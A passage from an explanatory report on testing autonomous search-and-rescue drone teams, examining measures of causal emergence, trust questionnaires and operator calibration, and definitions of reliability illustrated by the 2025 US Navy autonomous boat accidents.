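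These scores don't contradict the theory, which Rosas and colleagues say is about predictive power. But a tester who read "causal emergence" as evidence that the drones were influencing one another would be wrong. A tester could guard against this mistake by also calculating the score for a fake team, made by taking each drone's track from a different day's search. The drones in the fake team cannot have influenced one another, so only a real score well above the fake one would suggest interaction.

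### The correction of January 2026

*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) addresses the repeated subtraction. Its first correction estimates the information that all n parts share and adds it back n − 1 times, so the formula subtracts it only once. For the ten robots with one shared bit, the corrected score is −9 + 9 × 1 = 0. A score of zero makes sense because any one robot predicts the future as well as the whole group does.

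The correction can also reveal emergence that the original score misses. Suppose each of those ten robots has a second lamp that switches on and off at random, while the parity of all ten second lamps stays constant. V now consists of the shared bit and the parity, and carries 2 bits about its future. Each robot carries 1 bit, so the original score is 2 − 10 = −8. The correction adds back 9, leaving the 1 bit contributed by the parity.

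Further corrections add back what smaller groups of robots share (nine out of ten, for instance) and then adjust for the overlap between those groups. They make the estimate finer, but the number of terms to calculate grows quickly, so the tester can choose between speed and sensitivity.

Sas and colleagues tested the measure on the flocking model with ten simulated birds, running each setting 20 times. The table shows the average scores.

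| Simulated flock | Original Ψ | After the first correction |
|---|---|---|
| No avoidance, birds circle in a rigid formation | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Moderate avoidance, birds form a loose flock | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| High avoidance, movement almost random | 0.34 | Barely changed |

After the first correction, the rigid formation, which had appeared to fail, counted as emergent. With all the corrections, it scored higher than the loose flock, and the score fell steadily as the birds became less collective. Sas and colleagues had not expected this and want more simulations before anyone draws a firm conclusion. Two laboratories could therefore rank the same flocks differently if they applied different levels of correction.

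For real animals, they used recordings of ayu, a Japanese fish, swimming in groups of ten in a shallow tank. They took 10,000 successive positions from each of six recordings, again with the centre of the group as V. The original measure averaged −0.01, although the fish were visibly schooling. The first correction raised it to 0.98. A companion score, which tests whether the whole school helps to predict the movements of individual fish, stayed negative.

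The researchers expected a positive score for the fish because the school looked emergent to the naked eye. The positive result supports the correction, but they had no independent way of knowing how much emergence was present, so they couldn't check the score against a known value.

The new estimate also requires a choice of how to calculate shared information, which the original formula avoided. Of the several methods mathematicians have proposed, Sas and colleagues used the simplest, which takes the smallest amount of information that any single part carries about the future. They cite evidence that this method behaves much like the alternatives when the data follow a bell curve. But it counts information as shared even if the parts obtained it separately. For the ten drones wandering independently, it would raise the score from about 0.6 to about 1.1 bits, although they share no information.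 The correction therefore reduces the risk of missing emergence in a tight group but increases the risk of finding it where the parts move independently.

### What the scores would give a tester

Both measures start with a choice that presupposes some idea of the pattern, but a rescue service mostly fears behaviour that nobody has thought of. If the tester measures the entropy of headings, six drones circling over a gully look disordered, because at any moment they are flying in six different directions. The entropy of their positions would show the crowding, but the tester would have to think of measuring positions first. Rosas and colleagues faced the same difficulty with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules and form travelling shapes. They obtained a positive score of 0.58 using the types of shape on the board as V. They could choose that variable because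 enthusiasts had spent decades cataloguing the shapes.

The tester could try many attributes at once, but this would produce more false alarms. With 50 unrelated attributes and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, an ordinary search would set off at least one 92% of the time.

Rosas and colleagues offer a test that needs no candidate pattern. They show that a system has some emergent feature exactly when its parts together carry information about the future that they don't carry separately. To calculate this directly, a tester has to estimate how often every combination of states occurs, which current methods can do only for small systems. Suppose the tester divides the two square kilometres of hillside into 200 squares, each 100 metres across, and records only which square each drone is in. Six drones then have 200⁶, or 64 trillion, possible arrangements. Even with a positive result, the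 tester would know that some pattern existed without knowing which.

Neither number separates harmful patterns from useful ones. *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes positive emergence, such as cooperation, from negative emergence, such as collisions, deadlocks and failures. Which kind a pattern is depends on the mission. Six drones searching one gully waste most of their effort if the walker is elsewhere, but may save a life if the walker is there under a bush. The tester therefore also needs a measure of mission success, such as the time taken to find the dummy. An emergence score would be useful only if it revealed a problem earlier than the mission measure did, or helped explain why a search went badly.

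How much data a tester needs depends on what they want to know. The fish recordings contained 20 positions a second, so 10,000 positions covered a little over eight minutes. At the same rate, one 40-minute search would supply 48,000, which should be plenty for a score. But they would all come from one team on one hillside in one afternoon's weather, so they can't replace searches in other places. A long recording can also obscure a brief event. If the drones crowd together for 30 seconds, that affects only 600 of the 48,000 positions, or 1.25%, and the average may hardly change.

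Rosas and colleagues also assume that the observer records everything relevant and that the present state contains all that matters for predicting the next one. The drones' positions alone don't meet these conditions, because each drone carries a map of where it has been and a gust of wind may push all six sideways at once. A tester who also logged the maps and the wind would come closer to meeting them, but would have more variables and need more data.

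### Detecting without defining

Many engineers would say that testers don't need to settle any of this, because a program might detect unusual group behaviour without a general definition of emergence. Bonabeau and Dessalles, in *Detection and emergence*, define emergence through detection, which makes the observer part of the definition. If the observer is a fixed program, every tester can use the same one.

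Chen and colleagues review much work of this kind on engineered systems. Sharma and colleagues studied autonomous agents searching for targets. They made heat maps of where the agents spent their time, extracted the main features and used a clustering program to group runs with similar patterns. Singh and colleagues used simulations of unmanned aircraft swarms to identify group behaviours and assign them to an existing classification. According to the review, neither team measured the amount of emergence or needed to. Kalantari and colleagues went further and used entropy in a feedback loop that adjusts the system while it runs, with a proposed NASA swarm mission as their case study.

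A heat map would show the crowded gully clearly. Six drones flying for 40 minutes spend 240 drone-minutes in the air, an average of 1.2 in each of the 200 squares. A square with 20 drone-minutes would stand out, even if nobody had expected crowding there. But the map would not show that all six drones were sending their pictures at the same moment and blocking the radio channel, because it contains only positions. With detection, testers don't have to name the pattern in advance, but they still have to decide what to record.

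Chen and colleagues also devised a direct measure of influence between agents. They trained three simulated agents to push a box past obstacles, then calculated how much each agent's action would change if another agent's state changed slightly. Adding up these effects shows which agents the others depend on most. They found that hierarchies of dependence formed without anyone designing them and changed as the task moved from pushing the box straight to turning it.

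Drones that ignored one another would score zero on this measure, so it avoids the false positives that independent drones can produce with Ψ. A rescue service could also use it to learn, for instance, that five drones follow the sixth and that losing the sixth would be serious. However, the tester would need access to the trained software, which a manufacturer may not want to give. The measure also covers only dependence between agents, so it would not by itself reveal that the drones had gathered in the wrong place.

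A definition of emergent behaviour becomes harder to do without when someone wants to measure how well a detector works. Suppose that 10 searches in 1,000 contain behaviour that the rescue service would want to know about. A detector that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag about 59 searches. That would be very useful, since an expert could review 59 recordings instead of 1,000. But before anyone can calculate these rates, someone has to mark which searches contain such behaviour, as with the stored photographs used to test the search software, and they need a definition to do that.

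A tester can partly measure how well a detector finds emergent behaviour by planting known behaviours. An engineer secretly alters the software in some searches so that the drones crowd together, follow a leader or leave a strip unsearched, and the tester counts how many of the alterations the detector flags. This gives a repeatable detection rate for those behaviours under stated conditions. The rate could be much lower for behaviours that nobody thought to plant, and the tester has no comparable way to measure it.

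## What do measures of human trust measure?

A tester may not know what to record when measuring emergent behaviour. Data on trust seem easier to collect, because the tester can give the operator of the search drones one of the many trust questionnaires psychologists have written, but it is difficult to decide what a score of 5.2 out of 7 means.

### Attitude, trustworthiness and reliance

Much of this research, like DoD's working group in 2015, follows Lee and See in treating trust as an attitude. This attitude is roughly a person's belief that the system will help them reach their goals, even though the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Trust is Enough?* that this attitude then shapes reliance, which is the person's behaviour.

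Trust, reliance and trustworthiness can all differ from one another. Suppose the drones found the dummy in 19 of 20 trial searches, but one operator saw only the failure. That operator may trust them very little, yet still leave the last slope to them because it is getting dark and no ground party is free. An operator in another rescue service may trust the drones completely but check every picture because the rules require it. A tester who treated checking as a sign of distrust would wrongly conclude that the second operator trusts the drones less than the first.

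Mayer and colleagues, writing about organisations in 1995, defined trust differently from Lee and See, as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party based on expectations of how that party will behave. A tester using Lee and See's definition might ask the operator whether the drones will find the walker, while one using Mayer's might ask whether the operator would leave a slope unsearched because the drones had marked it empty. An operator could easily say yes to the first question and no to the second.

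Many researchers use neither definition. In *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), de Souza, Sousa and colleagues reviewed 34 articles on trust between people and robots, published between 2014 and 2024. Ten articles gave no definition of trust, and about as many used one their authors had put together. Six used Lee and See's definition and two used Mayer's.

Seven of the 34 articles were themselves reviews, and the other 27 assessed trust in some way. Nine of these used home-made questions, eight combined several kinds of measure, seven used validated questionnaires, and three relied mainly on interviews or similar reports. One home-made question was "How trustworthy did the robot appear to you?", and another asked how much the person would trust an automated system overall. Answers to these two questions would not be comparable even on the same scale,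 because the first is about the trustworthiness of one robot and the second is about automation in general.

De Souza and colleagues think this lack of clarity helps to explain why studies of trust sometimes contradict each other. But they also cite an earlier review that recommends choosing a definition to suit the context instead of looking for a single one. That advice is sensible for one development programme, but it doesn't help a buyer who wants to compare results from two. Only four of the 34 articles they reviewed dealt with mobile robots such as aircraft and road vehicles, so their review provides little evidence about drones in particular.

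### Three questionnaires

The checklist that Jian and colleagues published in 2000 has twelve statements, such as "I can trust the system" and "I am wary of the system". People rate their agreement with each from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Jian and colleagues chose the statements by asking people which words they associated with trust and distrust and how similar those words were. They concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one dimension. A tester can therefore reverse the scores for the statements about distrust by subtracting them from 8, then average all twelve scores.

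Schaefer's scale for human-robot interaction, which has a 14-item short version, uses percentages instead. People estimate, for example, what percentage of the time a robot is reliable, and the score is the average of their answers. A tester who compares a trust score of 80% with a success rate of 80% is comparing different quantities, because the trust score also includes answers about other things, such as how often the robot communicates.

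The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), which researchers developed with military operational testing in mind, has nine statements. Some concern the operator's understanding of the system and its limits, and the others its performance. An operator who knows why the drones fail in fog might score high on understanding and low on performance. Averaging all nine answers would hide that difference.

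Researchers usually check a questionnaire's internal consistency, which is how far people's answers to the different items rise and fall together. The common statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For k items with an average correlation of r between them, it is approximately

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With twelve items and an average correlation of 0.4, alpha is 4.8/5.4, or about 0.89, which most researchers would consider good. But alpha rises with the number of items, and four items with the same average correlation would give only 0.73. Alpha also doesn't show what the items have in common, so twelve questions about whether people find the drones likeable might produce an equally high value.

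### A questionnaire as a test method

For example, the trust test in *DECISIVE Test Methods Handbook* (2022), by Norton, Ahmadzadeh and colleagues, uses statements from two questionnaires. The US Army funded the handbook, which covers small drones that fly indoors and underground. Participants read about a task, such as mapping a ruined subway line, then watch a video of a drone doing it. The video shows the operator, with the drone's camera view inset. Participants answer a question or two to show they were paying attention, then rate nine statements from Jian's checklist and twelve from the Human-Computer Trust Measure.

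The test comes in two forms. To study a single feature, such as noise or a protective cage, the tester shows each participant one video and compares the groups that saw different videos. To compare two drones, the tester shows each participant both, asks which they would prefer, and has them rate their trust in one of the two, chosen at random. The table shows some average ratings from the handbook's example, in which the two drones flew in the dark.

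| Statement (1 = not at all, 7 = extremely) | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|
| I can trust the system | 5.82 | 4.51 |
| The system is reliable | 5.20 | 4.07 |
| I am familiar with the system | 4.79 | 4.17 |
| I am wary of the system | 3.57 | 4.37 |
| The system's actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome | 3.79 | 4.13 |

This method comes closer to a quantitative definition than the official documents do. It has a scale and a written procedure, and the tester states the task and the lighting. Another tester with the same videos and similar participants should get similar results.

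It is less clear that the ratings measure the kind of trust that matters to a rescue service. The participants never flew the drones and had nothing to lose. Norton and colleagues allow testers to recruit participants online and to edit a video so that a drone sounds quieter than it is. Editing is a good way to isolate the effect of noise, but the resulting score doesn't describe the real drone. The familiarity ratings are also odd, because people who had watched a short video rated their familiarity with drone A above the middle of the scale. They may have been expressing a good general impression of the drone instead.

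The analysis could also remove useful answers. The tester uses a standard rule, based on the middle half of the data, to discard ratings far from the rest. If the middle half of the ratings for "I can trust the system" runs from 5 to 6, the rule removes anything below 3.5. Norton and colleagues recommend removing no more than 10% of the data, but in a group of 30 the tester could still drop three people who rated their trust at 1 or 2. Those three might have noticed something about the drone that the others missed.

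### Is distrust the low end of trust?

The same data give some reason to doubt that distrust is simply the opposite of trust. People rated drone A 5.82 for trust and 3.57 for wariness. If the two were opposites, the wariness rating should have been about 2.18, the same distance from the other end of the scale. Ratings of the two drones also differed by 1.31 points on trust but by only 0.34 on harmful outcomes, and the smaller difference could easily be due to chance.

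People may trust one aspect of a system and be wary of another. Someone can believe that a drone will map the tunnel correctly and still be wary of its propellers. People may also avoid the ends of a scale, or misread negative statements after a run of positive ones. The example data can't show which explanation is right, but the answer affects the scores.

Norton and colleagues use all seven of the trusting statements from Jian's checklist but only two of the five distrustful ones. With the distrustful answers reversed, drone A averages 5.2 on these nine statements. On the seven trusting statements alone, it would average 5.5. If people had answered the three omitted statements much as they answered the two distrustful ones that were kept, the full checklist would give about 5.0. Drone A scores higher than drone B on all three versions, but the choice of version could decide whether drone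 A met a contract requirement of 5.2.

### Scores from different scales

Researchers can check whether two questionnaires agree by giving both to the same people after the same experience. Heron and Lau (2026) did this in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, a pilot study in which 29 people each solved two puzzles with a small talking robot. For some participants, the robot did little more than answer questions, while for the others it also offered encouragement and help when it detected frustration or hesitation. Everyone then completed shortened, reworded versions of Schaefer's scale and of a second scale, designed for industrial robots. The table gives the averages for the 24 people whose conversations with the robot worked well enough to be included.

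| | Plain robot | Encouraging robot |
|---|---|---|
| Trust on Schaefer's scale (0–100) | 59 | 77 |
| Trust on the industrial scale (converted to 0–100) | 39 | 67 |
| Accuracy on the puzzles | 60% | 66% |

Both scales ranked the robots in the same order, but with a pass mark of 50 the plain robot would pass on one scale and fail on the other. A tester can't convert one score into the other by adding a fixed number, because the scales differ by 20 points for one robot and 10 for the other. Heron and Lau point out that Schaefer's items are mostly judgements of the robot's performance, while many of the industrial items are about feelings, such as unease at the way it moved. Participants also answered Schaefer's items on a slider and the industrial items by choosing from a few fixed options. Both scales had high internal consistency, with alphas of 0.89 and 0.95, but high alphas are little evidence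 that two scales measure the same thing.

The encouraging robot gained much more trust without a statistically reliable gain in accuracy. Friendliness may raise trust scores whether or not the robot deserves it, but this study can't establish that. With only 10 people in one group and 14 in the other, it could easily have missed a real difference in accuracy. The researchers also coded the conversations and found helpful guidance in 84% of the encouraging robot's exchanges, compared with 68% of the plain robot's, so some of the extra trust may have been justified. The gain in trust also depended on which sessions were counted. Including the five failed conversations cut the estimated difference on Schaefer's scale from about 13 points to 7, and the plausible range then included zero.

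### A pass mark for trust

Beltrão and colleagues tried to determine how much trust is enough. They used the Human-Computer Trust Scale, which is closely related to the second questionnaire in the drone handbook. The score is the average of nine items answered from 1 to 5, with the two items about risk reversed. In two online studies, 711 people watched a video about police use of facial recognition and 227 watched one about using it for payments. After completing the scale, they chose a phrase to describe their trust, from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely".

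The researchers compared the scores with the phrases and derived three ranges. A score of 2.30 or less indicates too little trust, 2.31 to 3.60 indicates adequate trust, and 3.61 or more indicates too much. These are among the few numerical ranges for trust that come from a documented procedure.

However, the ranges set a fairly low threshold for too much trust. Someone who answers 4 ("agree") to each of the seven favourable items and 2 ("disagree") to both items about risk scores 4.0, which counts as too much trust even though the approval is fairly mild. Applying the ranges to the drone handbook's example gives an even stranger result. With the risk items reversed and the average converted from a seven-point to a five-point scale, drone A scores about 3.8 and drone B about 3.0. People would therefore trust drone A too much and drone B the right amount, even though nobody has reported how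 well either drone flies. A hurried buyer might well make this comparison, but it isn't strictly legitimate, because the questionnaires differ and the ranges come from studies of facial recognition.

The ranges contain no information about the system, so they can't detect too much trust in the ordinary sense. To do that, a tester also has to measure how well the drones perform. The researchers assumed from the start that complete trust is a warning sign. It would be one if the software were right 60% of the time, but much less so if it were right 99.99% of the time. The researchers say the ranges are a starting point for interpretation and shouldn't replace a detailed analysis.

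### What people do

A tester can watch operators instead of asking them about their trust. In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), Webb and Hunt discuss several signs of trust, including how often people step in, how quickly they decide, and how much work they leave to the robot. During a real search, a questionnaire that popped up on the operator's tablet would be unwelcome, but the tablet could log every intervention without anyone noticing.

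Webb and Hunt also ran an experiment in which 22 people each worked with two wheeled robots in a space of about 200 square metres. Sensors tracked everyone's movements, and the researchers deliberately cut communications during the task. One participant said afterwards, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." Changes in a person's trust were correlated with how closely their movements matched those of the robot they used most. Movement data might therefore give an early warning of falling trust, although the correlation doesn't show which causes which. The researchers measured the change in trust with Schaefer's questionnaire, so the movement measure can only be as valid as that questionnaire.

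Physical reactions are harder to interpret. Webb and Hunt cite evidence that people who trust a machine more show a smaller rise in heart rate when it has an accident, but they also suggest that heart rate could indicate how dangerous the surroundings are. If the operator's pulse quickens as the drones enter a ravine, the tester can't tell whether the operator doubts the drones or is worried about the walker. Gaze is also ambiguous, since people may stare for longer when they feel secure or when they feel uncertain.

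### The pilot's hand over the switch

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, looked for trust in the behaviour of people with a lot at stake. They used a two-seat light aircraft that could fly itself from gate to gate, either with a safety pilot aboard or under supervision from the ground. Tests from 2021 to 2023 produced about 200 hours of taxiing and flight data. Two test pilots and three engineers later reviewed cockpit videos and graphs of the aircraft's behaviour. They then estimated how much they had trusted the aircraft at each moment, from 0 to 1, and how much trust they had needed to leave it in control.

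The second quantity, the trust threshold, explains some behaviour that trust alone can't. During take-off and landing, the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengages the autopilot, while in cruise it rested elsewhere. The pilot may have trusted the aircraft just as much near the ground. If trust stays at 0.7 while the threshold is 0.3 for taxiing and 0.8 for landing, the pilot will take over on landing. A tester who counts interventions therefore learns about the gap between trust and the threshold, but not the value of either.

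Some interventions had little to do with doubts about safety. The autopilot accelerated and braked more gently than a human driver would, so pilots sometimes taxied manually to save time. Wang and colleagues treat this impatience as raising the threshold. This keeps their account consistent but makes it hard to refute, because without an independent measure of the threshold, one can explain any takeover afterwards as a fall in trust or a rise in the threshold.

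To measure the aircraft's stability, the crew had to rock it back and forth at different speeds. Pilots also accepted bigger and faster movements when they flew the aircraft themselves than when the autopilot did, even though they knew that the autopilot had finer control. An objective record of the autopilot's performance would not have predicted this difference.

The study has serious limits, most of which Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The flights were for developing the aircraft, and nobody recorded trust during them. Only five people, all of whom had conducted the tests, later rated how much they had trusted the aircraft, and they based their ratings partly on the number of disengagements and their own body language. Because the hovering hand was part of the evidence for the ratings, it cannot be used as an independent check on them. The researchers conclude that existing models help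 to interpret such behaviour but cannot yet predict trust in numbers.

### Estimating trust during a search

If trust varies from minute to minute, a score taken after a search may miss important changes. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) built a model that estimates trust continuously from what the machines are doing. In their experiment, 51 people supervised a simulated group of robots looking for 30 survivors in a 50 km by 50 km area. Each person adjusted how widely the robots spread out and did subtraction problems in spare moments. They also pressed a button whenever their trust rose or fell, and each press changed their recorded trust by 5 percentage points. If 45 seconds passed without a report, the simulation paused until they gave one.

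In simplified form, the model is

trust next = A × trust now + B × performance + G

where performance is high if the robots have recently been finding survivors quickly compared with their longer-term record. The model has one set of values for A, B and G when the robots are doing well and another when they are doing badly, so trust can fall at a different speed from the one at which it rises. If performance stays constant, trust moves towards some level and then settles. The closer A is to 1, the longer this takes. Williams and colleagues sorted people into three groups according to their values of A. The last two columns below, calculated from the groups' published values, show roughly how many time steps it takes for trust to cover half the distance to its settling level.

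| Group | Share of people | Robots doing badly | Robots doing well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 59% | 350 | 230 |
| Pessimistic (quick to lose trust) | 33% | 57 | 230 |
| Optimistic (quick to gain trust) | 8% | 170 | 24 |

The researchers fitted their models to each person's first full session and tested them on the second. A model for the person's group had a smaller maximum error than one for the whole population. For the pessimists and optimists, it also had a smaller maximum error than models fitted to individuals, probably because people reacted somewhat differently in the second session. A rescue service might therefore be able to assign a new operator to a group after a short trial and then estimate the operator's trust with few further questions.

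The evidence for these groups is limited, though, since only four of the 51 people (8%) were optimists. The pessimists' values of B are also puzzling. They are negative, so within each of the two sets the model predicts lower trust when the robots do better. The model may still predict the pessimists' reports well, but it would be risky to treat the formula as explaining how they think. And because the model is trained on button presses, it estimates the trust people would report and will reproduce any difference between their reports and their attitudes.

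The starting trust values can hide missing information. Participants completed Schaefer's short scale before each session and could mark items as not applicable. If someone marked every item that way, the researchers set their starting trust to 50%. The model needs a starting value, but this choice gives a person with no opinion the same score as someone who has thought about it and trusts the robots halfway.

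### An operator who looks well calibrated

Testers often check whether an operator's trust is calibrated by comparing the system's accuracy with the operator's reliance, both of which they can count. Suppose the search software labels 100 pictures as "person" or "no person" and gets 80 right. The operator looks at each picture and either accepts the label or overrules it.

| | Software right | Software wrong | Total |
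|---|---|---|---|
| Operator accepts | 72 | 12 | 84 |
| Operator overrules | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Over 100 pictures, the operator relies on the software 84% of the time and the software is right 80% of the time. These rates are close even though the operator accepted 12 of the software's 20 errors, or 60%, and overruled 8 of its correct labels. Each picture has only two possible labels, so overruling the software corrected the other 8 errors but introduced 8 new ones. The final number of correct labels is 72 + 8 = 80, the same as the software achieved alone.

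A second operator accepts 76 of the right labels and 4 of the wrong ones. Their reliance is 80%, almost the same as the first operator's, but their final accuracy is 76 + 16 = 92%. To show the difference, the tester has to report separate acceptance rates for right and wrong labels. The first operator accepted 90% of the right labels and 60% of the wrong ones, a gap of 30 percentage points. The second accepted 95% and 20%, a gap of 75 points. Someone who accepted labels at random would have a gap of about zero, whatever their overall reliance.

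Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. An average can hide poor resolution across situations as well as across single pictures. If half of the 100 pictures were taken in clear weather and half in fog, the software might label 48 of 50 correctly in clear weather and 32 of 50 in fog. An operator who accepts 84% of the labels in both conditions relies on the software too little in clear weather, where it is 96% accurate, and too much in fog, where it is 64% accurate.

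The rate at which an operator accepts the software's errors matters most and is the hardest to measure. If the operator accepts 12 of 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%, so the tester can't say whether the operator catches or misses most errors. More accurate software makes the rate harder to measure, because at 99% accuracy the operator would have to judge 2,000 pictures to encounter 20 errors. The tester could plant extra errors to save time, but the software would then seem less accurate than the real product, and the operator might trust it less.

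The acceptance rates still measure reliance. The operator may have accepted the 12 errors out of trust in the software, because the pictures were too dark to judge, or because six more were waiting. The reason doesn't change the final accuracy, but it matters a lot to anyone trying to improve it, since training might correct misplaced trust but would do little for dark pictures.

### Should a test measure trust at all?

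One could argue that testers should not measure trust. A trust score from one rescue service's operators may not hold for another's. A developer could also raise the score by making the drones friendlier or quieter, without helping them to find anyone. If the tester measures how well the drones perform and how often the drones and operator together find the dummy, any harm from misplaced trust should show up in the second result. Separating trust from trustworthiness, as DoD does, makes this approach possible.

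DoD seems to lean in this direction without dropping trust. It discusses trust as background, and its advice on planning tests includes methods and measures for the performance of human-autonomy teams. It also wants testers to build up evidence of trustworthiness through repeated tests as the system develops. But its team measures are still immature, so a tester who gives up trust questionnaires doesn't have a finished set of alternatives.

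The case for measuring trust is strongest where a trial differs from normal use. Operators in a trial use the drones because the tester has asked them to, but in service those who don't trust the drones may not use them, and no measure of team performance from the trial would predict that. Webb and Hunt propose surveying people before a mission to find those who trust a robot too much or too little, then explaining to them how it makes decisions and where it is likely to fail. Beltrão and colleagues also see early surveys as a way to anticipate problems, though they concede that nobody knows how reliably the surveyed attitudes predict behaviour.

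A rescue service could reasonably use both kinds of measure for different decisions. To decide whether to buy the drones, it would look at how often the team finds the dummy and at the two acceptance rates, reported separately for clear weather and fog. A questionnaire would be more useful afterwards, for finding out why the operators accepted 12 errors, though the service would probably learn more by showing them the 12 pictures and asking what they were thinking.

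## Why is the standard definition of reliability hard to apply?

Acceptance rates describe the operator, but the rescue service also needs to know how often the drones will work. It can start from the standard engineering definition of reliability, which is the probability that a system will perform a required function without failure for a given period under given conditions. The tester only has to specify the function, period and conditions.

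The standard definition of reliability is easy to apply to a drone's motor. The motor must turn at a given speed for 40 minutes in air between −5 and 30 °C, and it fails if it slows down or stops. The manufacturer can run 300 motors on benches and count the failures. The motors it sells will be nearly identical to the ones it tested, and nobody will update them every week.

People who work on AI don't always use this definition. Doyle, Tucci and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues*, collected terms from experts in fields including medicine, aerospace and defence. They define the reliability of AI as its demonstrated capacity to accomplish specific tasks, based on its previous performance, and warn that the literature is inconsistent on many of their terms. Their definition describes a past record and includes no period or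 conditions. If the drones found the dummy in 19 of 20 searches in June, their reliability under this definition is the same whether the next search is in June or in December fog, even though the probability of success may be very different.

### What counts as doing the job?

The search team's required function might be to search two square kilometres within 40 minutes and flag the missing walker. The invented log below covers 100 trial searches for a dummy.

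| What happened | Searches |
|---|---|
| All six drones finished on time and the team flagged the dummy | 84 |
| One drone landed early, but the others finished on time and flagged the dummy | 6 |
| The operator took over a drone that was heading for a cliff, and the team flagged the dummy on time | 4 |
| The team flagged the dummy after 43 minutes | 3 |
| The team never flagged the dummy | 3 |

If only a missed dummy counts as a failure, the team succeeded in 97% of the searches. Counting late searches as failures lowers this to 94%, adding the operator's interventions lowers it to 90%, and adding every lost drone lowers it to 84%. A manufacturer and a buyer could both apply the standard definition correctly and get results that differ by 13 percentage points.

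The four interventions are the hardest to classify. Developers of self-driving cars have the same problem, because trained drivers usually sit behind the wheel during tests and take control when something is about to go wrong. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock explain that developers can work out afterwards what the car would have done without the driver. A tester could do this for the drone and the cliff, but the result would only be an estimate of whether the drone would have crashed.

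Testers also need to choose the period carefully. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, list several ways to express a reliability requirement, including the rate of failures over time, the probability of failure each time the system is called on, and the probability of completing a mission without failure. They point out that flight-control failures are most likely to endanger an aircraft at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may make more sense than a rate per hour. If a drone fails in 1% of launches and never in the air, it has 1.5 failures per 100 flying hours on 40-minute searches, but 6 on 10-minute searches.

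Measuring the software separately doesn't avoid these choices. In the earlier example, the search software found 90% of the people in stored photographs. If a walker appears in five pictures and the software's errors are independent, it will miss the walker in all five only once in 100,000 searches. But if it misses people because they are lying under bushes, the walker will probably be under the same bush in every picture, and the chance of missing all five could be close to one in ten. To calculate a mission's reliability from that of a machine-learning component, the tester has to know how the component's errors cluster.

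### Two boats off California

A real accident raised similar questions in July 2025, when an autonomous boat stalled during a US Navy test off the coast of California. Reuters reported the following month that officials were trying to fix a software glitch when another boat struck the stalled one on its starboard side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. Rival companies Saronic and BlackSea Technologies had built the boats. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identifies the stalled boat, by its appearance, as a Saronic Corsair and the other as BlackSea's Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC).

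The number of failures depends on what the evaluator is assessing.

| Under assessment | What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| The exercise as a whole | It led to a collision | 1 |
| The Corsair | It stalled | 1 |
| The GARC | It didn't avoid a boat in its path | 1 |
| All the boats, counted separately | One stalled and one hit it | 2 |
| The software that linked the boats | It may have contributed to either event | 0, 1 or 2 |

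Suppose the trial had consisted of 20 runs with five boats each, and nothing else had gone wrong. The exercise would have succeeded in 19 of 20 runs (95%), and the boats in 98 of 100 attempts (98%). If an evaluator attributed both boats' failures to the outside software and did not count them against the boats, the boats' success rate would be 100%.

It is also unclear whether the collision should count against the GARC. If the test plan said that every boat would keep moving, the stall put the GARC outside its stated conditions. But boats drift at sea, and a navy would presumably want the GARC to avoid them.

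The public evidence doesn't show who was at fault. An anonymous person with direct knowledge told Reuters that there was a combination of software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomous software. The Navy and both builders declined to comment. The Pentagon unit that acquired technology for the tests paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the boats, but declined to explain why. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

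The anonymous person gave the same explanation for an accident a few weeks earlier. On 23 June, a support boat was towing an unmanned boat out of a harbour when the unmanned boat's engine started. The unmanned boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson who blamed an "inadvertent command" but didn't answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent it. The Maritime Executive reports that a person did. An evaluator who assesses only the machine might therefore leave this accident out, while one who assesses the machine and its crew together would include it. An evaluator who starts measuring when the mission begins would leave it out in either case, because the boat was still under tow, even though this was the accident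 that put a person in danger.

Public records of AI accidents also differ in how they count these events. OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025) covers both accidents in one entry, and its AI-generated summary attributes both to software glitches. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* covers only the capsizing. Estimating an accident rate by counting entries could therefore give a different result for each source.

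The boats' required function has since expanded. According to Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026), American forces have used Corsairs to strike a naval base in Iran, and a GARC took part in sinking an old warship off Hawaii. The commander of the GARC's unit said its designers had intended it for a limited set of tasks, and her unit had made it capable of escort and surveillance too. A failure rate measured on the original tasks would not apply to escorting a ship.

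### How many clean searches are enough?

Once the rescue service has decided what counts as a failure, it can calculate how much testing it needs. Let R be the reliability it requires for each search. If the searches are independent and the team's true reliability is exactly R, the probability that it completes n searches without failure is Rⁿ. A worse team has a smaller chance. To limit the chance that an inadequate team passes to 5%, the tester needs

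Rⁿ ≤ 0.05, and therefore n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(R)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For high reliabilities, n is roughly 3 divided by the acceptable failure probability. The last column gives the number of searches needed if the tester decides in advance to allow one failure.

| Required reliability per search | Searches with no failure | Searches with one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 29 | 46 |
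| 0.99 | 299 | 473 |
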